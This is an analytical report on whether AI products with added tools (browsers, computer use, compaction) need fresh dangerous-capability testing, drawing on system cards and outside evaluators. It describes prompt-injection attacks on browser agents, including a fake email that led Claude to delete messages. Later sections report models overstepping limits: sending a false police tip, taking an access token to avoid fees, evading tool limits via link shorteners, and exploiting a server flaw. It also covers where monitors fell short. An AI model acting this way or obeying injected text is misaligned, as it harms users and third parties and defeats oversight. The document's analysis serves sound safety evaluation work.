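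- Apollo Research switched compaction on for tasks where at least one earlier attempt had used more than 100,000 tokens. Overall performance rose slightly, but some settings got worse.

These results can be consistent with OpenAI's. Hacking often produces long logs and many dead ends, so compaction may help more there than on the tasks METR and Apollo used. But OpenAI compared the new model with older ones that had not had the same training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compaction from the effect of better training. Running the same network attacks on the new model with compaction switched off would measure compaction's effect more directly. The advisory group recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers can bring out a model's full ability.

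The classification changed with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and scored 90% on a benchmark of web application flaws, up from 87%. Its results on professional hacking exercises did not change. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning thresholds on all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High. Fortune (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman describing it as the first model that "hits" High, which is more certain than the card's precautionary wording.

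Irregular also tested this model but could not determine how much its capabilities had changed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of Irregular's network attack tests, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding agent with web search and GPT-5.2-thinking in its own scaffold, so the scores reflect differences in both models and scaffolds. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative stance that warning thresholds can trigger. It adds that the model did well on individual tasks but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

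One of OpenAI's simulated attacks shows how a better model can make a tool unnecessary. OpenAI designed the attack for an agent with a browser, because the expected solution relied on a flaw from 2025 that the model would need to look up. GPT-5.3-Codex had no browser and found the flaw by probing the service directly. A browser might only have saved it time, whereas an older model might have needed one to succeed.

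### GPT-6 Astra: a rating that assumes tools

The clearest change of classification in the second half of 2026 came with a new model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released Astra and classified it as Critical, based on what it could do with suitable tools and access. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

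Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the finding of a sharp rise. Irregular used real tasks against current software and hardware, without planting flaws or preparing a route to a solution. Astra did substantially better than an earlier model on easy, medium and hard tasks, though neither solved any in the most difficult group. The tests compared one model with another, so they don't show how much any particular tool adds.

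### Separating the tool from the training

To separate the two effects, a developer needs to test both the old model and the newly trained model, each with and without the tool. Suppose the developer in the invented example trained its October model to use a browser and then got these scores on the forty hacking tasks.

| Model | Without the browser | With the browser |
|---|---:|---:|
| April model | 12 | 14 |
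| October model, trained to browse | 16 | 24 |

The October product completes twelve more tasks than the April model and reaches the warning level of twenty-four. The browser alone adds two tasks and the training alone adds four. The model completes the other six only with both, because the training taught it to search well and the browser lets it search. If the developer had tested the April model with a browser and assumed the product would do about the same, it would have missed ten of the twelve additional tasks.

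The deep research card is the closest published equivalent, but it covers only the bottom row of this table. It shows how much a browser adds to a model that OpenAI had already trained to browse, which on clean tests was between nothing and a few percentage points. The card also includes scores for o1, but o1 was a different model that OpenAI had tested on older exercises, so comparing it with deep research combines the effects of a better underlying model, training to browse and changes to the test.

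The other comparisons have different weaknesses. METR and Apollo could switch compaction on and off in the same model, but compaction is part of a scaffold and gives no access to new information. SecureBio's questions were better suited to detecting a gain from search, but the comparison was between ChatGPT agent and o3, a different model. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT agent with and without browsing on a few tests. It found that browsing helped somewhat with laboratory knowledge but not with reproducing AI research papers, even though the original code was online.

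This evidence gives some support to a developer's argument that adding a browser to an unchanged model barely changes its dangerous capabilities. The measured gains were small on tasks the model could already attempt offline. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on finding scattered information. SecureBio saw an improvement on such tasks, and deep research's hacking exercises could not have shown one. The argument is also weaker for a model near a threshold, since OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High after only a small improvement.

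The case for retesting is much stronger when a product comes with further training. Deep research reached Medium in cybersecurity without using its browser, so a review of only the new tool would have missed the reason for the change. A rule that required new tests after any substantial training would have covered every launch in the first table, even if the rule didn't mention tools. These launches therefore provide little evidence about whether such a rule is enough when a developer adds tools without changing the weights.

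## Products launched on the model's existing assessment

Developers have also launched agents without publishing new dangerous-capability results for them. The tests they did publish mostly measured whether a hostile web page could take control of the agent. A company may have run other tests without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did and must judge the launch by the company's reasons for relying on the existing assessment. A developer can argue that the tool only lets the model apply skills it already has, that outside developers could already attach similar tools, that the original test included such tools, or that the model is far below every threshold.

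### Computer use in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The model looks at screenshots, counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, and sends clicks and keystrokes for other software to carry out. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gave the first full argument for treating such a tool as a small change in risk. It argued that computer use does not make a model much more skilled, and mainly has the effect of "lowering the barrier" to using skills the model already has. Anthropic's chief concern was therefore present-day harm, such as fraud or election interference, rather than catastrophe.

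Anthropic then checked the argument for relying on an earlier test by running a new one. It assessed the updated model, including computer use, against the severe risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that the model remained at AI Safety Level 2, the policy's tier of safeguards already in force.

Anthropic had also trained the model to use a computer, so this was more than adding a tool to unchanged weights. The training covered only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Developers should therefore be wary of predicting how much similar training will improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks.

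The agent also did poorly on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, scoring 14.9% where people generally score 70–75%. That was nearly twice the next-best model's score, but because the agent failed most of the tasks, its results can show only that computer use added little risk at the time. A model that used the same tool well might gain much more from it.

Anthropic wrote that computer use might worsen the risks of future models that needed Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and it preferred to introduce the tool early, while mistakes would do less harm. That is a reasonable case for an early release, but it also means that the 2024 finding needs checking again for each much stronger model.

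### Claude in the browser

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes tests with 123 prompt injections covering 29 attack scenarios. New protections reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%, which was lower than the rate for Anthropic's existing computer use tool.

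Some attacks worked only because of the new tool. An agent that reads a page's code can see form fields that are invisible to a person, and attackers can also hide instructions in a web address or tab title. On four such attack types, the new protections cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. Tests of the older screenshot-based agent would not have covered all of these attacks.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. To limit the damage, Anthropic restricted the pilot to trusted users, blocked financial sites, and had Claude ask before high-risk actions such as purchases. It also said that the rate had to come much closer to zero before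 a wider release, and that it needed real use to discover attacks its own testers had missed.

By the wider release in 2026, no attack from the original set succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without added safeguards, so the company replaced the set with stronger attacks from professional testers. The table shows results from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Probes scan web content for hostile instructions, and the classifier checks each action against the user's request.

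| Model | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 | Probes and classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The safeguards of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against the newer attacks. A test of safeguards can therefore become outdated as attackers improve, even if the developer changes nothing. The remaining risk also depends on how often people attack. At a success rate of 0.3%, a thousand independent attacks have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic found that the successful attacks caused only low-severity harm, but its help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still describes the chance of a successful attack as "non-zero".

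Anthropic loosened the agent's permissions in the same release. Claude can now act in the browser without a person approving each step, because the classifier approves actions it rates as safe. This does not change the agent's capabilities. Anthropic ran its injection tests with the classifier on, which is the right kind of test for a change in permissions.

Neither Chrome announcement includes results from weapons or hacking tests with the browser attached. Anthropic may have run such tests without publishing them, or relied on its assessments of the underlying models.

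### Cowork

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as an agent for people who do not write code. It can read files, fill in documents and browse the web. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Cowork as built on "the very same foundations" as its coding agent, Claude Code. This is fair evidence that Cowork added little capability, since a coding agent with a command line can already do most things on a computer.

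Security researchers found that Cowork had also inherited a known vulnerability from Claude Code, with which it shares its foundations. They warned that the agent would increasingly handle both sensitive material and untrusted material that the user had not checked for hostile instructions. The same flaw could do more harm in Cowork because a programmer might notice a strange command that an office worker would miss.

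The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities* cites Anthropic's own finding that attackers given ten attempts succeeded more than 30% of the time against Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. The article argues that IT administrators should decide what such an agent can access, because many individual users have never heard of prompt injection.

### Atlas

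OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. In agent mode, ChatGPT clicks and types in the user's own browser. On safety testing, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* refers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, the assessment in that card covered biology, hacking and autonomous work.

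ChatGPT agent was in some respects the more powerful product. It had a terminal, whereas the Atlas agent cannot run code in the browser, download files or open other programs on the computer. If the model in Atlas was no stronger than the one in ChatGPT agent, the July results are a sensible upper estimate of the Atlas agent's dangerous capabilities.

The two agents differ in what they can access. OpenAI built ChatGPT agent around a remote browser, while the agent in Atlas works in the user's own browser, where they may already be logged in to email, shops and a bank. To protect users in this setting, OpenAI made the Atlas agent pause on certain sensitive sites so that the user can watch, and it lets people run the agent logged out.

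Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses so the company can fix them before criminals use them. OpenAI wrote that an agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it does more for its user. The risk of attack grows with the agent's access and usefulness, even if its score on a hacking test stays the same.

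### One tool, ten models

In 2026, Anthropic made its computer use tool and a browser use tool generally available to outside developers (*Build production agents with computer use*). Channel Insider's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* calls the browser tool the key addition because it lets agents work on the web. The documentation page *Computer use tool* lists ten supported models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.1.

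Fully assessing every pairing would take ten assessments for a single tool. It is less work to test only the most capable model with the tool attached and treat the result as an upper limit for the others. This is reasonable for capability, provided the strongest model is at least as good as the others at every dangerous task. It does not work for behaviour or safeguards, because a weaker model may be more careless or easier to hijack.

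### How well the reasons hold

#### The tool only applies existing skills

A model's existing assessment still applies to a product with an added tool if the model failed the dangerous tasks because it lacked the skill, but not if it lacked only a fact or a means of acting that the tool supplies.

Anthropic's wording also supports an objection to its argument. Many capability thresholds concern how much a model helps a novice, and lowering the barrier to a skill can increase that help even if the skill is unchanged. A novice with correct written instructions may give up after a few error messages, whereas an agent can read them and continue. Anthropic dealt with this in 2024 by testing the model with the tool attached, which is better evidence than the argument alone.

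#### Outside developers could already attach such tools

Developers often publish the parts for an agent before they sell a finished one. Anthropic's *Computer use* documentation, for example, offers a working implementation with a web interface, example tools and the loop that runs the agent. When Anthropic launched its Chrome pilot, it noted that other browser agents were already emerging, but it gave this as a reason for urgent safety work, not for skipping tests.

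If the original assessment accounted for scaffolds as capable as the new product, the developer has already considered what the product adds. Otherwise, the argument implies that the original assessment was inadequate. In the invented example, the April test had no browser. If customers could have attached one in May, the score of twelve was already a poor guide to what they could do with the model, and the developer should have tested with a browser sooner.

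The argument is also weaker for novices who could not have built the agent themselves, especially if the finished product reaches millions of users. Repeated use of the argument can hide a large total change. A company could justify a consumer agent by pointing to its developer tools, then justify a more autonomous version by pointing to the consumer agent, without measuring how much the latest product differs from the model it first tested.

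#### The original test included the tool

The claim that the existing assessment included the tools is the best of the four reasons when it is true, because the developer has a measurement and does not need a prediction. But "included" can mean several things. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and, separately, safety evaluations for computer use and coding. Testing whether a model misuses a computer does not show how well it performs a biological or hacking task when it can control one.

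The evidence for Atlas has a similar gap, because OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent's hacking ability using tests without the browser. The biology results are a stronger basis for assessing a later browser product than the hacking results are.

A developer relying on this reason should be able to name the dangerous tasks on which the same weights were tested with the same kind of tool, a similar budget, and refusals removed. The reason no longer applies if the developer later changes the product's model, as OpenAI did with Operator.

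#### The model is far below every threshold

In 2024, Anthropic could say that its model needed only the safeguards already in place. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Claude Opus 4, released seven months later, was the company's first model with Level 3 protections. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. When the Chrome pilot began three months after that release, Anthropic could no longer argue that its strongest model was far from the threshold.

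OpenAI could not use this reason for Atlas in biology either, because it had already treated ChatGPT agent as High. The reason still holds for small or old models that score well below the warning level, as long as the developer measured that gap with good elicitation and counts all later additions against it.

Once a model reaches a threshold, a test of the safeguards in the new product may matter more than a new capability score.

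### Harm that comes from access

A launch can still cause harm when all four reasons apply, because they concern only what the model can do. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, a guide for the college's users, traces Cowork's risks to what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do. Anthropic found an example while testing its Chrome extension, before it added new defences. A fake email said the user's messages needed to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude selected and deleted them without asking. Deleting email takes almost no skill, but Claude could do it only because it had access to the inbox.

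#### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had the model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, sharing personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

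One page described a homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says its view may change with further analysis.

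Police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

#### The other cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the incidents into four categories. Models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it reported in July and September.

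Most of these actions arose when a model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". During a harmless statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 went further than anyone had authorised by taking an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and using it to query a database without paying the fee.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic reports neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, and that no outsider has verified the cases. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but told reporters that it showed the need for independent verification.

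Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on and Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the exercise's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

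The institute had asked the model to attack a simulated network, so the rate does not apply to a consumer product. In its September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases partly support this, since the actions during ordinary tasks were milder, but they also show that a model can overstep its authority without being told to attack.

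Google has had a similar incident. Bot Mutiny relays a report in The Verge that Gemini guessed credentials and got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google says the model stopped each time.

#### Why these cases do not show that a model crossed a threshold

Even very weak models can write two or three plausible sentences and press a submit button. The police tip is evidence of what Haiku 4.5 will do with a browser and loose instructions, not of whether it could materially help someone build a weapon or disable a power grid. If Anthropic had repeated its dangerous-capability tests that morning, a low score would have been correct, and the model could still have sent the tip that night.

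One case does involve hacking skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. This was a real multi-step attack, but Anthropic describes the flaw as basic, and a threshold for severe cyber risk requires much more than one success against a weak target. A developer that had rated the model as a poor hacker should treat such a case as a reason to repeat its hacking tests. Anthropic had already reported a large jump in this model's abilities, so the incident added more to what was known about its conduct than about its abilities.

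Anthropic's 2026 policy has one threshold that depends partly on access, the one for catastrophic sabotage, but a test agent filling in forms on random websites is far below it.

#### Tests of behaviour and safeguards

A behaviour test gives the agent ordinary work that includes tempting or ambiguous situations, and counts how often it oversteps. To test for behaviour like the police tip, testers could build copies of 200 websites with sensitive forms, such as benefit claims and emergency reports, and ask the agent to explore them. They should include small models and use the real product's instructions, since the gap in this case came partly from the instructions.

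Even a test with no improper submissions would leave some uncertainty about how often the agent makes them. An agent that improperly submits a form in 1.5% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 200 runs without doing so. If customers gave it 100,000 similar tasks a day, it would make about 1,500 improper submissions a day. Developers therefore need safeguards that block improper submissions and monitoring that detects any the safeguards fail to stop.

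Testers can assess those safeguards by replaying harmful actions and checking whether the system blocks them. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that stops an action before it runs if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The company also scanned transcripts for escapes. The police tip would not have met either condition, because the model had been deliberately given internet access and was using a public form. According to Rijo, Anthropic first reviewed hacking tests for severe incidents and only later looked for milder actions on real websites.

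Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked all of the described cases in the company's own test. That is a useful minimum, but the company already knew those cases when it ran the test. A stronger test would use new situations written by people who had not seen the tooling. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. This protects other people's websites, but tests of web agents must then rely on replicas, which may lack the odd pages or badly worded forms that cause trouble on the real web.
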